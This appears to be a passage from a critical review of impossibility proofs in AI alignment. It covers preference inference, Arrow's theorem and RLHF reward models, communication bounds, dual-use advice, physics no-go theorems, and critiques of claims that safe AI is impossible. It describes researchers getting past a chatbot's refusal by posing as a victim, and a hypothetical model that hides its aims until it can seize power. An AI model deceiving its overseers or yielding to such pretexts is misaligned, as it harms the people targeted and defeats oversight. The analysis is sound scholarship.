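Brcic and Yampolskiy class this theorem among results about indistinguishability, in which different causes produce identical data, so more data of the same kind cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit the data, also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. A program that outputs the true planner and reward function can be extended to apply one to the other, which yields Maria's policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations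 above. Each of them therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest one for the true pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so R and −R are almost equally simple whatever Maria really wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than these three, in which case a search for the simplest one would reject it. They argue that a realistic account of human bias needs a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. But detail counts against an explanation only if something shorter produces the same behaviour. If goals and biases generate what people do, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The true explanation would then be the simplest, though perhaps by only a few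 lines of code, and a different choice of programming language could reverse so small a difference.

We can solve this by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that we cannot get from observation. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even asking Maria what she wants requires one, because her answers are more behaviour and help only if we assume that she mostly answers truthfully.

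Weak assumptions rule out some explanations of Maria's behaviour. Assuming that she is not perfectly perverse rules out the minimiser, and assuming that she wants something rules out the pure habit. Other explanations remain, such as one on which she maximises R at weekends and follows a habit on weekdays. Researchers who use these methods therefore assume more. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the assumptions that economists and machine-learning researchers make. In one common model, people choose better options more often, in a fixed mathematical proportion. The frequencies of their choices then reveal the differences in value between options, but not the rewards. With ten situations and three options in each, there are thirty unknown rewards but only twenty independent frequencies, because the three in each situation must add up to 100 per cent.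 Researchers can recover the rewards by adding ten restrictions, such as fixing the reward of one option in each situation, provided they also know how much people discount the future.

Knowing what kind of bias people have is not always enough to infer their preferences from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose impatience is inconsistent, like someone who prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow but prefers £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. In general, the behaviour of such agents does not reveal enough about their preferences to determine which policy would serve them best.

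*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends assuming that people use their limited time and mental capacity rationally, and suggests that this assumption, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, but they thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

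Another way around the proof is to look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has an even better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, and someone who could read it would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. As with Agarwal's verifiers, the proof applies to an observer who sees only outputs. An observer of Alice's reasoning would still have to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob.

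### Combining the wishes of people who disagree

Even if an AI company knew everyone's preferences exactly, it would still have to combine them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are judging three replies to a medical question: a brief answer, a detailed answer and a referral to a doctor.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Brief | Detailed | Referral |
| Ben | Detailed | Referral | Brief |
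| Cara | Referral | Brief | Detailed |

Ann and Cara prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, Ann and Ben prefer the detailed answer to the referral, and Ben and Cara prefer the referral to the brief answer. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever reply the AI gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

Majority voting is only one method, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is general. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out the theorem for AI developers. In its familiar form, it states that with at least three options and two voters, no rule for combining rankings has all of these properties:

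- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- it produces a complete and consistent ranking, without circles;
- if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking (unanimity);
- the combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence);
- no single person's preferences always prevail (no dictator).

Arrow's original paper had two other conditions in place of unanimity, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out.

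The circle is also the core of a standard proof. A group is decisive if the combined ranking follows it whenever its members agree about two options. By unanimity, everyone together is decisive. Suppose Ann and Ben, who could each stand for a bloc of voters, are decisive together and have the rankings in the table. Both put the detailed answer above the referral, so the combined ranking does too. If it also puts the detailed answer above the brief one, it matches Ben's ranking of that pair and nobody else's. If it doesn't, the brief answer ranks at least as high as the detailed one and therefore above the referral, which matches only Ann's ranking of that pair. By independence, that person's ranking of the pair would prevail whatever people thought of the third option, and a further step extends this to every pair. So a decisive group of two or more always contains a smaller decisive group,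 and repeating the argument eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) was an early application of the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the people disagree, the reward model is in effect a voting rule.

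More recent work identifies the rule as the Borda rule, which ranks answers by how often they win against a randomly chosen rival. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *r* is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that the scores follow the Borda ranking if data is unlimited and the model is free to give each answer any score. The Borda rule favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. For Ann, Ben and Cara, each reply wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the circle becomes a tie.

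The Borda rule, which ranks answers by the share of pairwise comparisons they win, keeps all of Arrow's conditions except independence. Suppose that three out of five people prefer a cautious answer to a bold one. The cautious answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and ranks first. Suppose we then add a paraphrase of the bold answer that everybody likes slightly less. The cautious answer still wins 60 per cent, but the bold answer now wins 70 per cent, because it always beats its paraphrase. The bold answer therefore ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about the two original answers. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so, as Halpern and colleagues warn, the result can depend on how many near-copies the sample happens to contain.

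Real reward models can break more of the conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under the standard training method and many others, such a model can violate unanimity by scoring *b* above *a* even though everyone chooses *a* over *b*. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes this result as surprising. It can happen when *a* and *b* have almost identical features. Getting that pair wrong adds very little to the training error, while the weights that produce the mistake help the model fit other comparisons. The failure comes from restricting the form of the score, not from Arrow's theorem.

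Developers can choose a different compromise. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that imitate other voting rules, including Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority. Copeland's rule also gives up independence, but developers who use it make that choice openly. Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which uses no single score and optimises directly against people's pairwise preferences. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it would give each of the three replies a third of the time.

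Asking for only a winner instead of a full ranking does not help much, because a similar theorem covers that case. Not requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings helps more. For example, if people differ only about how long an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences cannot form a circle. For many questions, an AI can also avoid the vote by giving Ann a brief answer and Ben a detailed one, but this does not work when one person's answer affects everybody else, as with instructions for making a weapon.

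### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Arrow's conditions are all or nothing. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, instead calculates what agreement costs. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which scores possible states of the world between 0 and 1. The agents have different private information and exchange messages about it. They count as aligned once, for every objective, the scores that any two of them expect differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes the best case, with perfectly rational agents who have unlimited computing power and don't mislead one another. Even so, for some objectives, the number of bits they must exchange is at least

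Ω(M N² log(1/ε)),

where Ω means that the formula holds up to a constant factor.

In an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) proves the bound using objectives that add up the agents' private numbers. In the case of two agents, Ann knows a random number *x* between 0 and 1, Ben knows another, *y*, and the objective is their average. Ann's estimate depends on the exact value of *x* and Ben's on the exact value of *y*, so their estimates reliably come within ε of each other only when each agent knows the other's number to a precision of roughly ε. Describing a number that precisely takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is where the logarithm in the bound comes from. Giving the agents new numbers for each of the M objectives multiplies the number of bits by M.

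With ten agents, ten objectives, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is 10 × 10² × log₂(100), or about 6,600 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. Making the agreement a hundred times more precise only doubles the bound. Adding objectives raises it much faster. If every combination of forty yes-or-no features of a situation needs its own objective, M is about 1.1 trillion and the bound is about 90 terabytes. With eighty features, the bound is about a trillion times higher than that.

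The factor N² reflects the requirement that every pair of agents agree. N² is higher than necessary, at least for an average, because the agents could pass a running total from one to the next and then send the result back, which takes about 2N messages. Nayebi's practical advice rests mainly on M. Nayebi thinks "all human values" are too many to encode, so developers should settle on a short list, which would make alignment "tractable in principle". How bad the problem is therefore depends on whether human values amount to a vast number of unrelated objectives or whether a few principles cover most situations, in which case M is small.

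Nayebi also shows that agreement is achievable and gives upper limits on the resources it requires. For two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose standards, the limit for one protocol is a number with about 19 trillion digits, far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. That is the most this protocol could need, and a better one may need far less. A separate result gives a minimum for agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of covering everything evenly.

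### Advice that an attacker can also use

A short list of objectives can still contain two that conflict. Conitzer and colleagues asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as somebody who expected such treatment and wanted to be prepared, it listed typical tactics with examples, which a bully could use just as well. Their game between a defender and an attacker examines whether cleverer advice could avoid this. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

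- the AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy;
- in at least one game, the attacker still lacks the information to work out his;
- the AI gives both the same advice, because it cannot tell them apart.

The proof relies on the attacker's problem becoming easier once he knows the defender's best strategy. Finding his own best strategy from scratch is probably hard to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. But if he knows hers, he can see which of his attacks do equally well against it, and then he only has to solve a set of linear equations, which many processors can do quickly. So if the attacker can solve such equations and computes at least as well as the defender, he can make do with any advice that is good enough for her.

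A defender who plays her best strategy in a zero-sum game is guaranteed a certain minimum result on average, however well informed her opponent is. Public advice can therefore "harm" her only by removing the extra she might have won from an opponent who didn't know how to play.

A second model quantifies the loss. Treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and a defender and an attacker each search one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets all of it. Otherwise they share it equally. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she gets three quarters on average, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If it tells both, they search the same place and each gets half. The advice therefore gains her a quarter of the treasure, but only if the attacker doesn't get it too. Figures like these are more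 useful to a designer than a proof of impossibility alone, because the designer can weigh them against what it would take to identify users.

In some games, the AI can avoid the trade-off by choosing what to reveal. In one example, there are four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. With no advice, the defender wins half the time. If the AI always announces the situation to both players, she still wins half the time, because each side always wins in the situations it controls. But if the AI announces the situation only when the defender controls it, she wins all of those and half of the others, or three quarters overall. The attacker also hears these announcements but can't use them, because only the defender's choice matters in those situations.

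But silence can also reveal information. In another example, which is not zero-sum, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know her strength, he makes a minor attack and her payoff is 2. If an AI can prove to him that she is strong, it will do so whenever she is. When the AI is silent, he therefore infers that she is weak and launches a major attack. Her payoff is now 3 when she is strong and −10 when she is weak, an average of −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit beforehand to saying nothing.

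Since the three conditions cannot all hold, designers have to decide which to relax. They could make the advice less precise for everybody, but customers want useful answers, and companies that hold back lose business to competitors. Telling users apart is more promising. Conitzer and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already restricted early access to some of their most capable models to approved users. A chatbot could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. But an attacker can invent experiences, or behave well for several conversations to earn trust, and will do so whenever the advice is worth more to him than the trouble of pretending.

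## When a proof tells us something about real systems

Designers who accept Conitzer and colleagues' theorem still have to choose which of its three conditions to relax. Physicists have long faced the same choice with their own impossibility proofs, which they call no-go theorems. In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) concluded that physicists have repeatedly read too much into these proofs.

### What a no-go theorem leaves open

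Dardashti treats a no-go theorem as a contradiction among five things:

- a goal, which is whatever people hoped to achieve;
- physical assumptions, from which the proof starts;
- background assumptions, which the proof does not start from but which any acceptable solution must respect;
- a mathematical structure, which represents the physical assumptions;
- a framework, meaning the theory, model or branch of mathematics in which the proof takes place.

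The five cannot all hold, so at least one has to change. People usually give up the goal because the other four look like established science. But that choice needs separate evidence about how secure those four are, which the proof does not provide.

Dardashti's main example concerns two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries involve space and time. For instance, the laws of physics stay the same if a physicist moves the whole experiment a metre to the left. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another. Swapping protons and neutrons, for example, makes no difference to the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge the two kinds into one larger symmetry. One motive was that a neutron is slightly heavier than a proton, but the mathematics gives them equal masses if the internal symmetry is entirely independent of space and time.

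After several partial results by others, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can be combined only if neither affects the other. Most work on the problem then stopped. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists, working for different reasons, each combined the symmetries in a way the theorem seemed to forbid, and none of them mentioned the theorem in their first papers.

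The theorem was correct, but it had a sixth condition that nobody had listed. Coleman and Mandula represented symmetries by Lie algebras, a structure built on differences of the form *ab* − *ba*. The three groups used graded Lie algebras, which also allow sums of the form *ab* + *ba*. Mathematicians had known of this structure since the mid-1950s. The result, supersymmetry, became a large field of research. Experiments have not found the particles it predicts, so the episode shows only that the combination is mathematically possible.

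Another faulty reading lasted for decades. John von Neumann argued in 1932 that quantum mechanics could have no "hidden variables", meaning deeper facts that fix the outcomes for which the theory gives only probabilities. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed what he set out to prove, but few people noticed. Two physicists still called his proof "rather decisive" in 1963, although David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

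John Bell explained von Neumann's mistake in 1966. In suitable units, an electron's spin always measures +1 or −1, whatever the direction. In quantum mechanics, the average spin along a diagonal equals the sum of the averages along the two perpendicular directions, divided by √2. Von Neumann required the hidden values in each single electron to obey the same formula. But if the values along the perpendicular directions are both +1, the formula gives about 1.41 for the diagonal, and if they are +1 and −1, it gives 0. No measurement gives either result. His requirement therefore ruled out hidden variables from the start, and no experimental result called for it. Philosophers still disagree about the case, and Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread what von Neumann was claiming.

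Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood at first as "go theorems", because they list the places where somebody might find a way round them. One could object that his examples are mostly theorems that people did get round, but he also accepts that if researchers try the alternatives and each one leads to trouble, they have better grounds for reading the theorem as a real impossibility.

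Whether a theorem matters also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some theorems are striking to physicists asking what the world is like but don't constrain engineers asking what they can build. For example, Bell proved that no theory in which influences travel only locally, and never faster than light, can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. An engineer can still make an ordinary computer produce the same statistics by letting its parts exchange messages before they answer, though nobody would accept this as an account of two distant particles.

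### Two proofs that engineers live with

Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on whether a payment went through. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that they will reach agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash.

A computer waiting for a reply cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one. If it keeps waiting, it may wait forever, but if it goes ahead, the slow machine may already have made a different decision. The proof shows that every protocol has some starting position from which both decisions are still possible, and that from any such position a badly timed delay can keep both possible. If such delays keep occurring, the protocol never reaches a decision.

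Cloud services nevertheless depend on agreement protocols such as Paxos and Raft. These guarantee that no two computers ever decide differently, but their designers gave up guaranteeing that the computers will reach a decision. In practice, messages usually arrive within a predictable time, so the computers can treat a long silence as a crash and move on. During a bad network failure, the system may still stall, as the theorem implies.

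In other protocols, the designers give up determinism instead and let the computers toss coins. If three computers each toss a coin, all three coins match a quarter of the time. If a match ends the deadlock, the chance that it lasts for twenty rounds is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. An endless deadlock is still possible, but its probability is zero.

The halting problem has a similar practical answer. In the 2000s researchers at Microsoft built a tool called Terminator, which proved that routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Such tools look for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers has such a quantity. The method repeatedly replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The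 second number falls every time and never goes below zero, so the method always stops, whatever numbers it starts with.

When such a tool finds no suitable quantity, it returns "unknown" or runs out of time. Its designers accepted that it would not give an answer for every program. Programmers can usually accept this too, because they intend their loops to end and can rewrite one that the tool fails to analyze.

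### Limits that have held

Some impossibility theorems have proved much harder to get round. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate at which people can send data with as few errors as they like. For a common kind of noise, the maximum in bits per second is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 29,900 bits per second. Engineers spent half a century inventing better codes and came extremely close to Shannon's limit, but nobody has passed it. A customer who wants more can pay for more bandwidth or a stronger signal, and the improved channel then has a limit of its own.

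Heat engines have a similar limit. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*_hot and discards some at *T*_cold can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot of the heat taken in into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, this is about 66 per cent. The derivation relies on the second law of thermodynamics, which people have tried and failed to violate for two centuries.

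These limits are hard to get around for two reasons. First, the theorem's goal is one that people have, since anyone who sends data wants it to arrive without errors. Second, there is strong independent evidence that the assumptions hold, either from measurements of the particular channel or from a well-tested law. The application premises are therefore about as secure as such premises get, and much more secure than those of the claimed proofs about AI.

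### Human-level AI and data that could be anything

In one of the most ambitious proofs, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can feasibly build human-level AI by machine learning. They call it "possible in principle but provably infeasible". If they are right, the problem of aligning such a system would not arise.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs only a program of limited length that produces human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance. If there are a hundred possible behaviours and a human might show any of five in a given situation, a random guess is human-like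 5 per cent of the time, and her program has to beat that, even if only by a small margin. Real engineers have worse data and fewer methods, so if the task is intractable for her, it should be intractable for them.

The proof connects her task to a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. The puzzle starts with a set of examples, each consisting of an input and a one-bit answer. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the goal is to find out which. A fast learner like Ingenia's would make this easy, because one could run it on the examples and test whether the program it produces does better than chance on new ones. A fast learner would therefore solve a problem for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

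Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. Ingenia's learner only has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in the puzzle may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A learner that is good at human behaviour might fail on those examples and so not solve the puzzle. The proof succeeds only for a learner that works on every such source, which is a far stronger requirement.

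Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same argument then implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Both tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves. Some learning methods suit some kinds of structure, and nobody has shown that no method suits the structure of human behaviour.

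In Dardashti's terms, the weak part of the proof is its mathematical structure. Van Rooij and colleagues represent human behaviour by an arbitrary distribution, much as Coleman and Mandula represented symmetries by Lie algebras. Requiring success on arbitrary data makes the task harder, so the proof cannot be defended by saying that its ideal conditions can only make the task easier.

Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key, no learner can predict the result. But no other person could predict it either, so an AI's failure to do so would hardly show that it falls short of human ability. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible. After these objections, the theorem shows only that some computable functions cannot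 be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have believed since the 1980s.

### A target with no volume

Besides its argument about listing rules, *The Alignment Trap* contains a geometric argument that training cannot find a safe system. A neural network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and training moves the point along a path. Yao claims that the safe networks form a set of "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area. A point chosen at random has zero probability of being in such a set.

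The idea is more plausible than it may sound, because a safe system has to meet many requirements at once. If each requirement were an exact equation, it would typically remove a dimension from the set of acceptable systems, and a path chosen without regard to the remaining set would almost certainly miss it. Yao also argues that standards must tighten as AI becomes more powerful. A system that makes a thousand decisions a second and errs once in a billion will still fail about every 11.6 days.

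Yao's own definitions, however, imply that the set of safe networks has volume if any network is safer than the threshold requires. Yao assigns each network a safety margin, counts the network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and states that the margin varies continuously with the weights. Take a network with a margin of 0.3 when ε is 0.1, and suppose that moving the weights a distance *d* changes the margin by at most 2*d*. Every network within a distance of 0.1 then has a margin of at least 0.1 and is safe. These networks fill a ball, so the set of safe networks has volume. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small step can make any safe network unsafe, but this can be true only of networks whose margin is exactly ε.

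An experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a probability of causing a hazard below 1 per cent. This standard is looser than the theorem's, but random sampling would practically never hit a set of measure zero.

Even if safety did consist of exact equations, training could still reach a set with no volume, because its steps are not random. For example, a network with two weights might be safe only at the point (1, 2). We can train it to reduce the squared distance from that point, with a step size that halves the distance each time. After twenty steps, the network is about a million times closer to the point, wherever it started.

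Yao's theorem about training paths excludes such cases by assumption. One axiom states that the safe set is thin, and another that training paths do not meet thin sets. The second holds for generic paths, which have no special relation to the set, but training that penalises distance from safety creates such a relation. Finding a penalty that measures safety well enough is the hard part, and the geometry doesn't show whether people can do it. The paper's discussion section calls its results "not a declaration of impossibility", which is closer to what the paper establishes than the logical contradiction it claims at the start.

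A later paper, Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), starts instead from the fact that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Yao argues that most smooth functions are full of "catastrophes", points where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output, and that a network able to approximate them must therefore be full of catastrophes too. But a type of network that can approximate these functions can also approximate functions whose output never changes sharply, including the one that answers "no" to everything. For one common type of network, Yao also counts every bend in the function as a catastrophe. The function |*x*| has a bend at zero, yet its output never changes by more than its input.

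The argument therefore also needs the premise that real tasks are themselves catastrophic. Yao's evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a very different answer. These reveal a serious and persistent weakness in neural networks, but they are poor evidence about the tasks. If people see the same animal in a picture before and after the change, the correct label has not jumped, so a system could label both pictures correctly without jumping either.

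### Infinitely many hidden rules

The philosopher Marcus Arvan bases his argument on a problem about evidence. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025), he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All observations before that date fit both rules equally well. The date has passed without any AI taking power, but the same problem arises for any of the infinitely many later dates.

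Nelson Goodman raised a similar puzzle in the mid-twentieth century. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the rule "emeralds are green" but also the rule "emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards". We still expect emeralds to stay green, because the simpler rule seems far more likely. *Do Infinite Alternatives Make AI Alignment Impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, explains why the same reasoning may not work for AI. Training can have complicated, unintended effects on how a model will behave later, so we can't safely assume that the simplest account of its behaviour is correct.

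Arvan's argument is strongest when it concerns a model that reasons strategically. Unlike an emerald, which has no reason to look green, a model with hidden aims has a reason to behave well until misbehaving would serve those aims. Good behaviour in a test is then little or no evidence that the model is honest rather than waiting for its chance. Nor has anyone tested a model that actually had power over humanity. Arvan adds that studying a model's internals does not solve the problem, because researchers can do so in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.

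All this supports the conclusion that tests cannot prove a model will be aligned in every future situation. Arvan goes further and says that reliable alignment is impossible and that people would probably discover misalignment only after harm. This stronger claim requires the premise that the combined probability of the misaligned rules is high, which does not follow from there being infinitely many of them. Suppose the first misaligned rule has a probability of 1/2,000, the next 1/4,000, the next 1/8,000, and so on without end. Their total probability is only 1/1,000. The true total could be much higher, but we need evidence about what training produces to find out.

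The argument also counts against Arvan's own remedy. He recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. Relying on these requires predicting how an AI will respond to rewards and threats, but infinitely many rules also fit its past responses. If limited evidence can justify trust in deterrence, it may sometimes justify trust in a model.

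### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that even an AI with good goals would eventually escape control. Their theory concerns artificial general intelligence in the form of machinery that makes, repairs and improves its own parts without human help. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, making such a system compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle".

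The argument draws on natural selection. Parts of the machinery vary, and variants with side effects that help them last longer or get copied more often become more common, whether or not the AI wants them to. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts this with the more familiar worry that an AI will seek power as a means to its goals, because selection acts from outside and needs no goal. Computer hardware does not need oxygen and tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so over time selection would favour changes to the planet that suit machines and make it uninhabitable for us.

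Ellen and Landry argue that even an aligned AI that noticed this could not correct enough of it. To control its effects, it would have to detect them, model them, compare them with what humans need and counteract any harm. The monitoring components have side effects too, which need more monitoring. And no system can model every interaction between its components and the rest of the world. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, therefore calls any external form of alignment "strictly impossible" in the long term.

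The argument depends on the premise that holding back selection requires more control than any possible system could have. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, another presentation of the theory, called this premise the main crux and found the case for it plausible but not strong enough. Showing that control is incomplete does not establish the premise, since a thermostat can keep a room warm without tracking every molecule in it.

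Controlling some kinds of error also takes surprisingly few resources. If each of three copies of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given place, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, so tripling the storage makes errors over thirty times rarer. Ellen objects that this protects stored information, not the atmosphere, and that physical side effects have no list of correct values to check against. The objection is fair, and controlling side effects is a different problem, but it doesn't follow that doing so always takes too many resources. Another critic suggested that a civilisation of AIs might hold strong norms against pollution, which could resist selection as some human customs resist economic pressure.

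Timescale matters as well. The commenter suspected that the proofs rely on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Even over infinite time, disaster is certain only if the risk does not shrink too quickly. With a constant risk of one in a million per year, disaster becomes more likely than not after about 690,000 years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. Landry expects the process to take less than 500 years, but that estimate depends on rates of copying, variation and correction for machines that do not yet exist. The theory describes a real pressure, but how strong it would be is an empirical question.

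### How much a proof should move an estimate

Writers sympathetic to impossibility claims have also acknowledged gaps of this kind. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark each result as proved, not proved or not rigorously proved. They mark Alfonseca and colleagues' containment theorem as proved, but they record a less than rigorous proof "under degenerate conditions" for the claim that AI is uncontrollable, which Yampolskiy has promoted more than anyone else.

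These conditions involve orders that refer to themselves. An AI ordered to disobey cannot do as it was told, because it disobeys the order by obeying it and obeys by disobeying. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this concerns only explicit control, in which an agent takes orders literally. It applies equally to humans, even to a person's control over themselves. They leave open whether people could control an AI that uses common sense or works out what its users intend. Their survey lists several other well-known claims as unproved, including that no intelligent system can give a fully accurate and comprehensible explanation of certain decisions.

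A proof with a doubtful application premise is still worth something, and we can calculate how much. Suppose that a theorem is certain and that its application premise has a probability of 0.3. If the premise is true, the conclusion follows. If it is false, the theorem has no bearing on the matter, and we have to rely on other evidence, which we can suppose gives the conclusion a probability of 0.5. The overall probability is

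0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Although the theorem is certain, the conclusion still has about a one-in-three chance of being false. The next table shows how this probability changes with the two inputs.

| Probability of the application premise | Conclusion, if other evidence gives 0.1 | Conclusion, if other evidence gives 0.5 | Conclusion, if other evidence gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
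| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A premise can seem plausible and still have a probability of only 0.3. It might combine three independent statements, each about 67 per cent likely, such as that the theorem's definition of safety is the one we care about, that real systems have the assumed structure, and that the worst cases arise in practice. If the proof also has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, the probability that the theorem and its premise are both sound is 0.27, and the probability of the conclusion falls to about 0.64.

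A conclusion drawn from a proof can be much more certain if it stays close to what was proved. It is almost certain that no program can detect harm perfectly in every possible program, because Alfonseca and colleagues proved something close to that. The claim that a particular company cannot make its next model safe matters much more to most people, but deriving it from the same theorem takes many more premises. An estimate of how likely a conclusion is to be true has to use the same conclusion throughout.

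Refuting an impossibility proof also has a limited effect. If someone shows that the application premise in our example is false, the probability of the conclusion falls from 0.65 to 0.5, because the other evidence is unaffected.

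## Hallucination: one question with both theorems and measurements

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Researchers have proved theorems about hallucination and measured how often models hallucinate, so we can compare what the theorems imply with the measurements. Two of the theorems seem to contradict each other. One implies that every model makes infinitely many errors, and the other implies that errors can be as rare as we like.

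### Correct answers chosen to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved the first of these in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a program that answers every question, and they assume each question has exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

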